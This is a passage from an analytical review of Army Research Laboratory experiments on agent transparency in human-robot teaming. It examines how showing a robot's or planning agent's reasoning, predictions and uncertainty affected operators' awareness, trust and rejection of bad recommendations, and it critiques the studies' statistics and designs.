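Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues report no significant gain in comprehension from adding the motivator alone, possibly because a motivator means little by itself. "Resources" doesn't explain a detour very well, but it becomes clearer next to a forecast that the robot will use a lot of them.

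Trust was highest when the display showed all three levels, and significantly higher than with level 1 alone or levels 1 and 2 (η² = .097). This effect is somewhat larger than the effects on situation awareness. In a summary of the study, Bhaskara attributes the increase to information about the robot's reasoning, but Selkowitz and colleagues found it when the display also included predictions.

*Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017), a paper on two of the laboratory's studies, concludes that transparency can help people calibrate their trust properly. The trust scores from the squad robot experiment are weak evidence for this, because the experiment did not vary the robot's reliability.

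Adding uncertainty markings to the display did not improve awareness further, and trust declined slightly, though not significantly. Bhaskara suggests that too much information may overwhelm the operator. But people reported no more workload with the fullest display, so there is little direct evidence that it overwhelmed them.

Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues think the task didn't require the extra detail. That seems the better explanation, because the participants had no decisions to make about the robot's route. A commander choosing between two routes would care whether a hazard was definitely on one of them or only somewhere nearby, but that distinction is much less useful to someone who is only watching the robot.

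Participants rated their workload and the display's usability about the same in all four conditions. But Selkowitz and colleagues found more "cognitive processing" with the higher-level displays, as indicated by longer fixations, the pauses when the eyes rest on one spot. A longer fixation could mean that an icon is harder to interpret, or that the person is getting more out of it. The better awareness scores fit the second explanation, but people may have been working a bit harder without noticing. Because the ratings cover a whole task, they could easily miss a small extra effort each time someone looks at the screen. On a real patrol, that effort could matter even if the soldier doesn't notice it, because a soldier can't watch the surroundings while looking at the display.

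### When the robot makes mistakes

The third study, *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wright, Chen and Lakhmani, 2020), varied the robot's reliability as well as its explanations. Participants looked out for targets while watching simulated squads, each with an ASM, cross a training course. The soldiers and the reliable robot always responded correctly to events, but the unreliable robot sometimes misinterpreted them and did the wrong thing.

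According to the Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019), an article about the study, the robot's surface explanations showed its action, the reasons for it and the expected outcome. In some trials, the robot gave in-depth explanations, which also showed the logic behind its decision. Each participant saw all four combinations of the two explanation types and two levels of reliability.

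In the third experiment, the in-depth explanations made no measurable difference to awareness, workload or the number of targets people detected. This is consistent with the second experiment, in which people benefited when the display included predictions, because even the surface explanation in the third included a reason and a prediction. It was therefore closer to the 1+2+3 display than to the simpler ones. For a designer with a small screen, these results support keeping the icons and leaving out the detailed logic.

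The robot's mistakes affected people much more than the kind of explanation it gave. After seeing a mistake, people rated the robot as less reliable and trusted it less, whichever kind of explanation they had. Their ratings recovered slowly if it made no further errors, but their confidence in those ratings did not recover during the remaining trials. They also found the unreliable robot less likable, intelligent, safe and lifelike.

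A lower rating can be reasonable even after a robot has stopped making mistakes. If a robot gets the first of ten events wrong and the next nine right, its record is 90 percent, and an observer has no particular reason to think the fault has gone away. Slow recovery in the ratings is roughly what would happen if people were keeping count. To tell whether people rated the robot too low, the researchers would need to compare the ratings with its actual error rate.

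These results give some support to the idea that trust should follow reliability, since people trusted the unreliable robot less. But according to the 2014 model, transparency should help people adjust their trust this way, and here they did so with either kind of explanation. The errors were probably obvious enough by themselves, because the soldiers beside the robot always responded correctly. The in-depth explanations might have been more useful if the mistakes had been hard to see, such as choosing a sensible-looking route based on an old map.

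The order of the trials could also influence the ratings, because errors have a lasting effect. Someone who sees the unreliable robot early may still be wary when the reliable one appears.

The in-depth explanations did raise trust in one respect, the robot's collecting and filtering of information. Wright suggests that detailed explanations may reduce some of the effects of unreliability for specific tasks. That is possible, and it makes some sense that people would trust a robot's sensors more after seeing how it used the sensor data. But this category matches one of four stages in a trust questionnaire Boyce and colleagues had used. If Wright and colleagues tested all four separately without a correction, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 19 percent (1 − 0.95⁴, if the tests were independent). The finding needs to be replicated before anyone designs a display around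 it.

### Watching without taking part

In these experiments, people watched the robot, answered questions and looked for threats, but couldn't tell it to stop or take another route. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a review of 17 experiments, distinguishes "monitoring only" from supervising an agent or responding to its proposals.

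A monitoring experiment can show whether people notice and understand what is on a display, but not whether they would use that understanding well. Participants who only monitored the robot could not accept or override its choices, so even the study with an unreliable robot measured opinions of its mistakes rather than attempts to correct them.

People may also pay attention differently when nothing depends on what they do. Boyce and colleagues called their task "primarily passive" and cited earlier research with soldiers on foot, in which video game experience was related to performance on an active task but not on a passive one. A soldier whose water is on the robot has a stronger reason to check its battery than a student paid by the hour. The soldier has much more to do, though, so a display that took little effort to use in the laboratory might be harder to use on patrol.

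The students in the first experiment also lacked the outside knowledge that could help a soldier spot an error in the robot's reasoning. The display might therefore help soldiers more than these results suggest, though experienced soldiers might predict the robot's behaviour well enough without it.

This makes some of the project's public claims look too strong. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), a conference paper on the squad robot and the IMPACT planning software, states that task performance "consistently" improved as agents became more transparent. In the earlier first ASM experiment, awareness did not improve steadily, and participants had no task beyond monitoring the robot and answering questions. The second experiment supports the narrower claim that people who saw the robot's predictions understood it better and trusted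 it more.

Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues planned to add controls to the display so that a soldier could, for example, change the priority of the robot's constraints. A soldier who saw that the robot was taking a detour to save its motors could then tell it to put time first, and researchers could measure whether the water arrived sooner.

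## Experiments with agents that recommend plans and routes

In the Army's other two research programmes on the SAT model, participants could overrule the agent. One used a simulation from the IMPACT project, in which an agent proposed plans for several unmanned vehicles. The other used RoboLeader, a research agent that manages a team of robots for one operator, to suggest detours for a convoy. In the first experiment of each programme, people rejected more of the agent's bad recommendations when they could see its reasons. In the IMPACT experiment, they rejected even more when they could also see what the agent was uncertain about. In the convoy experiment, however, also showing the age of the agent's information removed most of the benefit of showing its reasons.

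### Choosing between two plans

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which college students directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. Before each mission, the students monitored the vehicles and received four intelligence messages, two of which were relevant to the task. The agent then recommended plan A and offered plan B as an alternative, and the student chose one. Each student completed eight missions with each of three displays. In three of every eight missions, plan A was wrong because the agent's calculations left something out, such as the commander's intent or a piece of intelligence.

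The basic display showed the plans without reasons (Level 1). The 1+2 display added a text box and a pie-like chart whose wedges represented factors such as speed and coverage. The 1+2+3 display also showed uncertainty. For example, a line of text might read "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed", and the matching wedge and vehicle icon became transparent.

Bhaskara gives the acceptance and rejection rates for the two fuller displays and the size of each gain. The rates for the basic display are calculated from those gains. The last column averages the two rates, weighted by the number of good and bad plans.

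| Display | Good plans accepted | Bad plans rejected | Right choices overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| 1+2 | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| 1+2+3, including uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Students with the basic display did only slightly better than if they had accepted plan A every time, which would have been right in 62.5 percent of missions. The agent's reasons helped them accept good plans and reject bad ones. Adding information about uncertainty raised the rejection of bad plans by another 14 percentage points, but the 2-point gain in accepting good plans was not significant.

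The uncertainty information must have made students better at telling good plans from bad, because they rejected more of the bad plans without rejecting more of the good ones. If it had only made them more suspicious, they would have rejected more of both. This is the best support in the Army's experiments for the 2014 prediction that a transparent display improves both proper use and proper disuse.

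The supporting information on the display was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. To catch a wrong recommendation, the students had to notice that the agent's reasons left out something they knew from the intelligence messages, much as an operator might know that a suspicious drone was friendly. A note about fog and speed could help because it showed them where their own knowledge might change the answer. The uncertainty markings on the squad robot's display had no measurable benefit, but the people watching that robot didn't have to choose a plan.

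Mercado and colleagues measured trust with a questionnaire that covers four stages of an agent's work, and analysed the two relevant ones. Participants trusted the agent's decisions more with the fullest display than with the basic one. Their trust in its analysis of information did not change, which the researchers had expected because that information was always accurate.

The students' choices are better evidence of calibration than these ratings. With the fullest display, students rated the agent's decisions as more trustworthy and also rejected more of its bad plans. This fits what Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues suggested, that people can come to trust an agent's ability to recognise its limits, though the questionnaire included no direct question about this.

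Neither workload nor response time increased. In contrast, Helldin and colleagues had found that information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty helped people classify targets but slowed them down and increased their workload.

### Why the second IMPACT experiment took people longer

The fullest display in the first experiment combined the agent's predictions with its uncertainty, so we can't tell from the results which of them helped. In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, Stowers, Barnes and colleagues (2020) used a similar task, in which participants defended a base with several kinds of unmanned vehicle. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe this experiment as a replication with a slightly different interface and list its three displays as 1+2, 1+2+3 and 1+2+3+U (all three levels plus uncertainty).

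At the first of these levels, the display showed how heavily the agent weighted time, fuel, vehicle capability and sensor coverage, and gave reasons such as one aircraft being the fastest available. The next display added the expected success of each plan and a prediction of which vehicle would arrive first. The fullest display added what information the agent lacked and what it had assumed instead. In one mission, the length of the search was uncertain, and the agent assumed that the vehicles would find the man quickly. An operator whose intelligence report placed the man in thick woodland could see that this assumption was doubtful.

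Performance was again best with the fullest display, and trust calibration was better with the fuller displays. Workload did not rise significantly. The experiment supports fuller displays in general, but it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from uncertainty information. Bhaskara notes that an early account of the work ranked the displays by how often people accepted good plans, with 1+2 lowest and 1+2+3+U highest, but gave no statistics for the differences. The 2020 article also describes the conditions differently, as basic information, then reasoning, then uncertainty, with no display that added predictions separately.

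The trust ratings don't match those of the first experiment very well. Here, trust in the agent's ability to analyse information rose, while in the first experiment this was the part of the questionnaire where ratings had not changed. Chen and colleagues' 2017 paper on two of the laboratory's studies also reports that trust stopped rising once the display included uncertainty. People may well trust a more transparent agent more, but these results don't establish which part of its work they trust.

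People took significantly longer to decide with the fuller displays, which Stowers and colleagues attribute to the time needed to process the extra information. That is probably part of the explanation, but students in the first experiment also received more information and were no slower.

The layout changed between the two experiments. In the first, students got the extra information from text, a chart and the appearance of the vehicles on the map. In the second, most of it was in a separate area below the map, as sentences and sliding scales. Reading two or three sentences about each plan takes longer than noticing that an icon has become transparent, and people had to look away from the map to read them. This is the most likely reason for the difference, although a proper test would compare the two layouts with the same information in each.

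A few extra seconds matter little when someone is planning a search, but more when a vehicle is heading towards a threat. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), an evaluation of the interface that included a focus group and an experiment, found that perceived usability seemed to fall with the fullest display, which included uncertainty, even though performance improved.

### A convoy and the reasons for a detour

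RoboLeader takes goals from a human supervisor and gives orders to less capable robots. In earlier research it had shortened missions, but people sometimes did worse when it had more autonomy, and they accepted its suggestions too readily, a tendency called automation bias. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes two experiments on whether people would accept fewer bad suggestions if RoboLeader explained itself. The researchers varied only the reasoning it gave, which belongs to Level 2 of the SAT model.

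In the first experiment, 60 people with an average age of 21 each guided a convoy along three simulated routes. Each route took about half an hour. The convoy consisted of the participant's own vehicle, an unmanned aircraft and an unmanned ground vehicle. Icons on the map marked possible hazards on the planned route, and command sent messages confirming that a hazard was real or reporting that it had cleared. When the convoy approached a marked area, RoboLeader recommended a detour, which the participant could accept or reject. Six of its 18 recommendations were wrong.

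At the same time, the participants searched camera feeds for threats, answered questions from command and ignored messages meant for other units. A new message arrived about every 30 seconds.

The participants were in three groups of 20. The first group saw only that RoboLeader recommended a change of route. The second also saw the reason, such as "Dense Fog". The third saw the reason and how many hours ago RoboLeader had received the report.

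Every participant had enough information from the map and command to choose correctly without RoboLeader. Seeing RoboLeader's reasons could still make its mistakes easier to spot. If command had just reported that the fog was gone, and RoboLeader recommended a detour because of fog, the recommendation was clearly out of date. Participants who saw no reason had to remember which hazard lay ahead and match it to the right message while also watching the cameras.

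The percentages below come from the average numbers of mistakes that Wright and colleagues report.

| RoboLeader's message | Good detours accepted | Bad detours rejected | Route score (maximum 18) | Trust (12 to 84) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reason | 93% | 46% | 14.1 | 58.6 |
| Reason | 91% | 81% | 15.7 | 54.4 |
| Reason and age of report | 94% | 56% | 14.7 | 61.6 |

People who saw only the reason accepted significantly fewer bad detours than either of the other groups. People who also saw the age of the report did not do significantly better than people who saw no reason. Neither workload nor overall decision time differed significantly between the groups.

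The results for the whole task are weaker. A participant who accepted every recommendation would have scored 12 out of 18. The group that saw only the reason scored higher than the group that saw no reason, but the difference was not quite significant (p = .053). It also scored higher than the group that saw the age of the report as well, but that difference was not significant either. The evidence that more detail can hurt therefore comes mainly from the bad detours, where the operator matters most.

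Performance also varied widely within the group that saw the fullest message. Twelve people in the experiment made every route decision correctly, and six of them were in this group, so the age of the report evidently did not confuse everyone. But the group also included most of the people who saw reasons and still accepted more than half of the bad detours.

The group that rejected the most bad detours trusted the agent least, and significantly less than the group with the fullest message did. Lower trust may be better calibrated for an agent that is wrong a third of the time. A designer who chose the message with the highest trust rating would have picked one with which people accepted 44 percent of the bad detours.

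Wright and colleagues count each accepted bad detour as complacent behaviour. That label is a little harsh, because they had told participants that the alternative route was at least as safe as the original. Someone who was unsure whether the fog had cleared could reasonably choose the detour out of caution. All three groups received the same instruction, though, so the instruction doesn't explain why the groups behaved differently.

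### Was the age of the report ambiguous?

Wright and colleagues think people deferred to RoboLeader because the age of the report was ambiguous. The number was not a measure of confidence or uncertainty, so participants had to work out for themselves what it meant, which isn't always easy. Fog can clear within an hour, but a roadside bomb reported an hour ago is probably still there. One person might therefore doubt a report marked "1 hour", while another might be reassured that it is recent.

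Wright and colleagues also suggest that the extra information overwhelmed people, but their data give this little support. The extra information was a single number, and people who saw it reported less time pressure and frustration than those who saw only the reason, although these differences were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They also did better on questions about what was around the convoy. The researchers suspect that they did so by neglecting the route decisions. This is possible, but people who were overwhelmed would probably have done worse on both.

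*Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect On Operator Workload* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2016) links increased effort with more complacent behaviour. The effort ratings in the first convoy experiment don't show that pattern. They averaged 76 out of 100 when the agent gave no reason, 71 when it gave a reason and 72 when it also gave the age of the report.

It is also unclear whether the people who saw the fullest message were complacent. Complacent people would presumably accept a recommendation quickly, but this group took an average of 7.9 seconds to accept a bad detour and 8.1 seconds to reject one. They seem to have thought about their answers in both cases and sometimes reached the wrong conclusion. The group that saw only the reason accepted few bad detours but did so faster, in 6.1 seconds, which looks more like carelessness.

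*The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* examined whether eye movements could distinguish complacency from mistakes in processing the information. In the Army's full report on the first convoy experiment, pupil size and the number and length of fixations did not differ significantly between groups. Only 12 people in each group had complete eye-tracking data, so the analysis could easily have missed a moderate difference.

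The ambiguity explanation fits these results better than the overload explanation does. Another possible explanation is that an exact time makes a report look more credible, so people accept the recommendation because it seems well founded. That would also explain why trust was highest in that group.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by rewording the message to "This report is older than command's last message," which contains similar information but leaves much less to interpret. If people still accepted too many bad detours, ambiguity would not be the main problem. Researchers could also compare reports of different ages. Ambiguity should cause the most mistakes when it is hard to judge whether a report is still current, while added credibility should cause mistakes more evenly across ages.

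### When operators know about both routes

Participants in the first convoy experiment knew nothing about the proposed detour except that it was at least as safe as the original route. In the second experiment, the map showed possible hazards on both routes. RoboLeader's reasons had little overall effect on how often participants accepted bad detours in that experiment, probably because participants could compare the routes themselves.

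Adding the age of the report again seemed to make performance worse. People also decided faster this time, which fits complacency better than the decision times in the first experiment did. The same message may have confused people who knew little about the alternative and led better-informed people to stop checking. If this speculation is right, the two experiments need different explanations.

The results also depended on the participants' attitudes to automation. Before the task, they completed a questionnaire on their potential for complacency, and the researchers split them at the median score into a high and a low group. The two groups accepted bad detours about equally often when RoboLeader gave no reason. When it gave one, with or without the age of the report, the low group did better.

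Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues conclude that the agent's reasons seemed to hurt the more complacent people more than they helped anyone. Someone already inclined to believe a machine might accept a plausible reason that a more sceptical person would check against the map. The researchers suggest that designers could vary how much reasoning an agent gives according to the operator's knowledge and personality.

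It seems too early to do that based on personality. The same questionnaire did not predict acceptance of bad recommendations, trust or awareness in the first experiment. Wright and colleagues also measured two kinds of spatial ability, control of attention and working memory, and compared these traits with several outcomes, so some apparent patterns could easily be due to chance. The labels "high" and "low" are also relative. Scores in the first experiment ran from 28 to 49 on a scale from 16 to 80, so nobody in the high group scored near the top of the scale.

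### Whole levels and extra detail

People did best with the fullest display in the IMPACT experiments, but with a moderate amount of detail in the first convoy experiment. These results are compatible because the IMPACT experiments added whole levels of the SAT model, while the convoy experiment added detail within Level 2.

The difference is better explained by what people had to do with the information than by how much they received. Amount alone can't explain it, because RoboLeader's fullest message, which contained a hazard and a time, had less information than IMPACT's 1+2 display. IMPACT's note that fog might affect a vehicle's speed in an unknown way identified the uncertainty for the student. RoboLeader's "Dense Fog" followed by "1 hour" did not, so the participant had to estimate how long fog lasts and decide whether the recommendation still made sense. Convoy participants also had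 to do this while monitoring cameras and messages, whereas the IMPACT students did their monitoring before they received the mission.

The effect of adding information depends on more than whether it introduces a new level or only extra detail. Bhaskara reviews two more experiments by Wright and others from 2015, in which participants directed a simulated squad between checkpoints and tried to use as few resources as possible. The simplest display coloured each route by the time or energy it needed. The next added reasons, and the fullest added a graph of each choice's predicted effect on resources over the whole mission.

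The displays made no difference to resource use in the first of those experiments. In the second, which added a robot to the squad, people who saw reasons used less fuel than those who saw only the coloured routes, but people who saw both reasons and predictions used more fuel than those who saw reasons but no predictions. Adding these Level 3 predictions seems to have made performance worse for fuel, though battery use did not differ.

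The most consistent result is that giving a basic reason for a recommendation helps people who lack the information to judge it themselves. It raised the rejection rate for bad plans from 55 to 67 percent in the first IMPACT experiment, and for bad detours from 46 to 81 percent in the first convoy experiment. Further information may help or hurt, and designers can't tell which unless they test it with people who have to make the decision.

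Asking users which display they prefer is not enough to evaluate it. In the first convoy experiment, the group that rejected the most bad detours gave RoboLeader the lowest usability rating. In the second IMPACT experiment, showing uncertainty information improved performance but seemed to lower usability ratings. People may dislike a display because it makes them consider whether the agent is wrong, even though that is part of its purpose.

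### Students, simulated agents and a fixed error rate

Participants in the IMPACT experiments were college students. Wright and colleagues recruited participants through a university system that was also open to local residents, and gave them $15 an hour or course credit. Of the 76 people recruited for the first convoy experiment, 3 fell asleep during the session. As with the squad robot, soldiers might get more out of the display than students did. Soldiers would probably know whether to act on an hour-old report of fog, so seeing the report's age might help them, even though it seemed to mislead many of these participants.

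The agents were simulations too. For the IMPACT experiments, the researchers used an agent that was separate from the IMPACT system developed for trained military personnel and that they could quickly reconfigure to show different levels of transparency. This gave them good control over what people saw, but a real planning program might produce explanations that are incomplete, badly worded or wrong. The experiments don't show what happens when an agent gives a convincing but false reason.

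*The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Automation Bias* is probably an earlier account of the first convoy experiment rather than a replication, because it describes the same task with limited information and the same 66 percent reliability.

The agents were wrong in three of eight missions or six of 18 detours, depending on the experiment, whichever display people used. Someone who encounters a mistake every few minutes has a good reason to keep checking. Complacency is a greater danger with systems that are nearly always right, so these results may not apply well to an agent that makes one mistake in a hundred. Because the error rate was constant, the experiments also couldn't test whether people's trust would adjust to changes in the agent's reliability.

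Overruling the agent was easier than it would be in practice, because whenever the agent was wrong, the only alternative was right. In the IMPACT experiments, a student who rejected plan A automatically got plan B, and in the convoy, rejecting a detour meant keeping to the original route. Participants therefore could not make one of the errors on the 2014 list, recognising a bad proposal but replacing it with another bad one. An operator in the field who spots a flaw in a plan may still have to come up with a better plan.

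## The 2018 revision and tests of two-way communication

The 2014 model covered only what the agent shows the person. The Army team's revision, the dynamic SAT model, adds information that flows from the person to the agent. For example, an operator who spots a flaw in a plan could explain it to the agent and let the agent fix it. The team published the revision in 2018 in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, but the idea is more than a year older. The journal received the paper in September 2016, and Chen, Selkowitz and colleagues briefly described an expanded model in *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* in March 2017.

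### Why the team revised the model

Lakhmani (2019), in *Transparency and Communication Patterns in Human-Robot Teaming*, explains that the original model assumed automated systems that worked in silence and was a guide to making them more usable tools. By the 2018 revision, agents used more machine learning, and those in the Army's own projects had to balance several priorities in changing surroundings. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues expected such agents to become teammates that share tasks with people and adapt to them.

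The 2018 revision draws largely on research about human teams. People in good teams know each other's skills, habits and responsibilities, so they can predict what the others will do. A soldier who knows that a colleague is watching the back door doesn't need to check it. If the colleague is a robot, the soldier needs to know whether the robot treats watching the door as its task, and the 2014 levels don't clearly cover this. Joseph Lyons, a researcher on trust in machines, had already proposed that an agent should show which tasks belong to the human, which belong to the agent and which need both.

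The three Army programmes gave only indirect support for the change, because the experimenters varied what the agent told people but not what people told the agent. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues acknowledge that it "remains to be seen" how much information from the human would help. They also limit the revision mostly to agents that can learn from human input or at least understand it.

### Six influences between the levels

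The dynamic model divides an agent's decision-making into three parts that correspond to the three levels: goals and actions, reasoning, and projections. The projections include what the agent knows about its limitations. A change in any part can change the other two, so the levels may no longer be independent. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary vehicle that has to visit a tree and a sign.

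| Influence | How it works | What happens to the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Goals to reasoning | The plan determines which constraints matter | It decides to go to the tree, so it considers what could help or hinder that trip |
| Goals to projections | The plan limits the possible outcomes | It predicts that it will reach the tree and not the sign |
| Reasoning to projections | A new constraint changes the forecast | It meets an obstruction and revises its prediction |
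| Projections to reasoning | Experience changes what the agent takes into account | After reaching the tree, it treats the obstruction as something to avoid |
| Reasoning to goals | A better understanding of the constraints suggests a new plan or goal | It chooses a route to the sign that avoids the obstruction |
| Projections to goals | A failed prediction makes the agent replan | It expected to reach the sign but is stuck in mud, so it makes getting out its new goal |

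The upper three rows are the "feed-forward" influences, and the lower three are "feedback". Once the mud changes the vehicle's goal to getting out, different constraints matter, such as how well its wheels grip, and its old forecast of reaching the sign no longer holds. The new goal therefore connects the two groups by setting off the feed-forward influences again.

Updating only part of a display could therefore mislead people. If the screen showed the new goal of getting out of the mud but kept the old arrival time, the operator might send someone to wait at the sign.

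The loops are a conceptual account of an agent, and real software may not match them. A planning program with separate lists of goals and constraints fits quite well. A neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands may have nothing that corresponds to some of the influences, and a display that showed them would give a made-up account of the agent instead of its actual reasoning.

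### How the human can change the agent's decisions

The human, like mud and obstructions, affects the vehicle's decisions from outside. But Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues give the human a "privileged loop", meaning that the human can intervene at any time in any of the three parts. The operator could change the vehicle's goal by telling it to skip the tree, its reasoning by reporting that someone has cleared the obstruction, or its forecast by reporting that rain will slow the trip. Without this help, the vehicle might not detect the mud until it drives into it.

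The agent also needs information about the human's intentions and constraints and the overall objective. Otherwise it could make an excellent plan for the wrong purpose. In the revised model, the human and the agent keep each other informed about their own tasks and their contributions to any shared task.

A display built on the revision should therefore show how the agent understands itself, the human's task and the tasks they share. It should also support "tweaking", so the operator can correct each of the three SAT components. In the water delivery example, the operator could mark the drone as friendly and have the robot recalculate the risk of the short route. Under the 2014 model, it would have been enough for the display to let the operator notice the error.

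The IMPACT system for trained military personnel already had some of these controls, which let operators revise the constraints behind a plan and ask for more of the agent's rationale. For the simpler version used in experiments, Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues suggested a chat box, which would need either extensive operator training or an agent that could read ordinary language well. The second option is far more practical now than in 2018.

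They hoped that two-way communication would make people less likely to follow bad advice. They cite a study of flight-planning software by Smith, McCoy and Layton, in which 36 percent of people who saw the system's poor recommendation before exploring for themselves chose it. They also thought two-way communication could prevent information overload, since operators could tell the agent what they needed.

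Both benefits depend on operators making the effort to communicate. *Bidirectional Communications in Human–Agent Teaming* (Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2003 study by Fong and colleagues in which people guided a robot remotely and could exchange questions with it. Most people answered the robot's questions, but nobody asked it any, because they thought they could infer its state from its performance. An operator who believes everything is fine may not use a correction button either.

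The model also does not specify what the agent should do when the human's correction conflicts with the agent's own evidence. For example, the operator might tell the vehicle that the ground is dry while its wheels are slipping. An agent that accepts every correction will accept mistaken ones too, and operators do make mistakes, as students did when they rejected good plans in the first IMPACT experiment.

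### A robot that asks about the human's priorities

Lakhmani called the dynamic model "untested" and ran an experiment on two parts of it: whether the robot asks the human questions and whether it shows how it understands the human. The analysis covered 40 people with an average age of 21 and excluded nine others, mostly because of equipment or experimenter errors.

Each participant worked with a simulated robot that was searching a building. On one screen, the participant watched the area outside and clicked a button to identify people, vehicles, obstacles and intruders. The other screen showed a map, the robot's camera feed and icons for the robot's goal, priority and predicted outcome. To keep people out of the building, the participant warned the robot when someone approached the entrance, and the robot chased intruders away.

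Each participant completed four scenarios of about six minutes. In two of them, the display had a second set of icons showing the robot's understanding of the participant's goal, priority and predicted outcome. In two, the robot asked "What is your current priority?" during each event, and the participant clicked on either information flow or robot safety. The four scenarios covered every combination of having or not having these two features. Each scenario paused five times for questions about the situation.

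| Display and communication | Correct identifications (maximum 28) | Missed events | Questions about reasons and priorities answered correctly | Workload (0 to 100) | Robot's perceived intelligence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's icons, no questions | 27.3 | 0.58 | 72% | 43.7 | 3.57 |
| Robot's icons, with questions | 26.3 | 1.25 | 72% | 42.4 | 3.88 |
| Both sets of icons, no questions | 26.6 | 1.10 | 76% | 44.2 | 3.76 |
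| Both sets of icons, with questions | 26.7 | 1.05 | 77% | 47.3 | 3.93 |

When the robot asked questions, people correctly identified slightly fewer events (an average of 26.5, compared with 26.9 when it didn't, p = .02) and missed slightly more (p = .04). They didn't click the wrong button significantly more often, so they probably ran out of time while dealing with the question on the other screen. The difference of about half an event out of 28 is small, but a missed event on a real patrol could be an armed person.

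People also rated the robot that asked questions as more intelligent, more likeable and more animate, by about 0.2 points on five-point scales. They didn't trust it significantly more, and their awareness of the situation was no better.

Lakhmani compares the drop in correct identifications to the time and attention that human teammates spend keeping each other informed. This makes sense for the questions, but it doesn't explain the whole pattern. With only the robot's icons on the screen, the questions lowered correct identifications by 1.0. The second set of icons, without questions, lowered them by 0.7. If these drops added up, people with both the questions and the second set of icons would have scored about 25.6, but they scored 26.7.

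The second set of icons may have made the questions easier to answer. It showed what the robot thought the person's priority was, and the robot was always right, so people could have read the answer off the screen. The pattern could also be due to chance. Lakhmani reports it as significant at p = .05, but the test statistic, 3.97, is just below the 4.09 needed for significance at that level. With 15 outcomes and three tests on each, about two results would be significant by chance.

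The second set of icons had no significant effect by itself. The most promising result was that people answered more of the questions about reasons and priorities correctly with the extra icons (about 77 percent, against 72 without them, p = .07). Lakhmani reports the same statistics for questions about the future, but the averages for those questions were almost identical, at about 43 percent with or without the extra icons. The repeated statistics look like a copying error, so only the results for reasons and priorities support developing the icons further.

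People had little need for the second set because they already knew their own priorities, and the robot never misunderstood them, so they had nothing to correct. The simulation was also scripted, so the icons couldn't help them keep intruders out. Such a display would be more useful if the robot sometimes got the person's intentions wrong, as the squad robot might after misinterpreting a shout.

*Exploring the Effect of Communication Patterns and Transparency on Performance* (Lakhmani, Wright and colleagues, 2019) probably reports the same experiment, since it covers the same two variables and came out in the same year as the dissertation.

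### A robot that agrees or disagrees

In the later experiment by Wright and colleagues, participants could correct the robot. The task was similar, and 32 participants provided usable data. When someone entered the area outside the building, the robot gave its assessment of whether the person was dangerous and what they were doing, then asked if the assessment was right. Participants who answered no could choose from three alternatives, one of which was always correct.

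For 15 participants, the conversation ended there, a style the researchers call directive. For the other 17, the robot then reported whether it agreed with the participant, a style they call nondirective. Everyone completed a quiet scenario and a busy one, in which a new pedestrian or vehicle appeared about every ten seconds and every five seconds, respectively.

The robot's final reply seemed to slow people down when they were busy. In the busy scenario, the nondirective group took an average of 6.0 seconds to identify a dangerous person, compared with 4.0 seconds in the directive group (p = .022). In the quiet scenario, both groups took about four seconds. This fits Lakhmani's results because communication again took attention away from watching the area.

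Most of the other differences in performance are less certain. For example, the nondirective group correctly identified 59 percent of the ordinary people in the area, compared with 73 percent in the directive group, but the difference was not significant (p = .122). Wright and colleagues counted medium or larger effects as differences even when they weren't significant, because the sample was too small for reliable significance tests. But small samples also make estimates of effect size unreliable. The estimated effect is 0.58 standard deviations, with a rough 95 percent confidence interval from −0.1 to 1.3, so the true difference could be zero or very large.

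Trust, situation awareness and opinions of the robot did not differ between the groups. The researchers had expected people to react badly to a robot that could disagree with them, so the result is mildly encouraging for designers who want an agent to question a doubtful correction.

Neither the robot's questions nor the participants' corrections affected the simulation's outcome. The experiment therefore measured the drawbacks of talking to the robot without giving people the main benefit, a robot that acts on what they tell it. It also had no group with one-way communication, so it can't show whether two-way communication is better. Wright and colleagues cite two sources for their statement that earlier work had demonstrated the benefits of two-way communication. One is the 2018 paper, which proposed two-way communication without testing it. The other is the 2019 paper by Lakhmani and colleagues,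 and the results in Lakhmani's dissertation were mixed.

### A robot trainer that changes the workout

Gymmy, a robot that leads exercise sessions, comes closer to an agent that responds to a person. It demonstrates exercises and uses a camera to count the user's correct repetitions. In *A transparency-based action model implemented in a robotic physical trainer*, Aharony, Krakovski and Edan (2023) adapted ideas from the 2014 SAT model and two other transparency models and tested the result on Gymmy.

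They designed three versions. In the simplest, Gymmy explained each exercise but chose the number of repetitions at random. The intermediate version based the number on information from the user and explained the choice. The fullest version also took the user's performance into account and described what to expect from the session. For example, if the user completed every repetition, Gymmy said it would increase the number in the next exercise. Halfway through, it asked whether the user wanted more repetitions, fewer or the same number.

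In a pilot study, 51 engineering students could not reliably tell the three versions apart, so the researchers dropped the intermediate one. In the main experiment, 21 residents of an independent living facility, aged 75 to 85, tried the simplest and fullest versions. They found the fullest version more useful and easier to use, had a better attitude towards it and preferred it overall.

This is some evidence that people like an agent that acts on what it learns from them. But the fullest version also gave people a more sensible workout, since the version it was compared with chose the number of repetitions at random. People might have liked it just as much if it had adjusted the repetitions without explaining why. To separate the effect of adapting from the effect of explaining, Aharony and colleagues would need to test a version that adapts without explanation and another that explains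 an equally good fixed programme.

### The parts without a direct test

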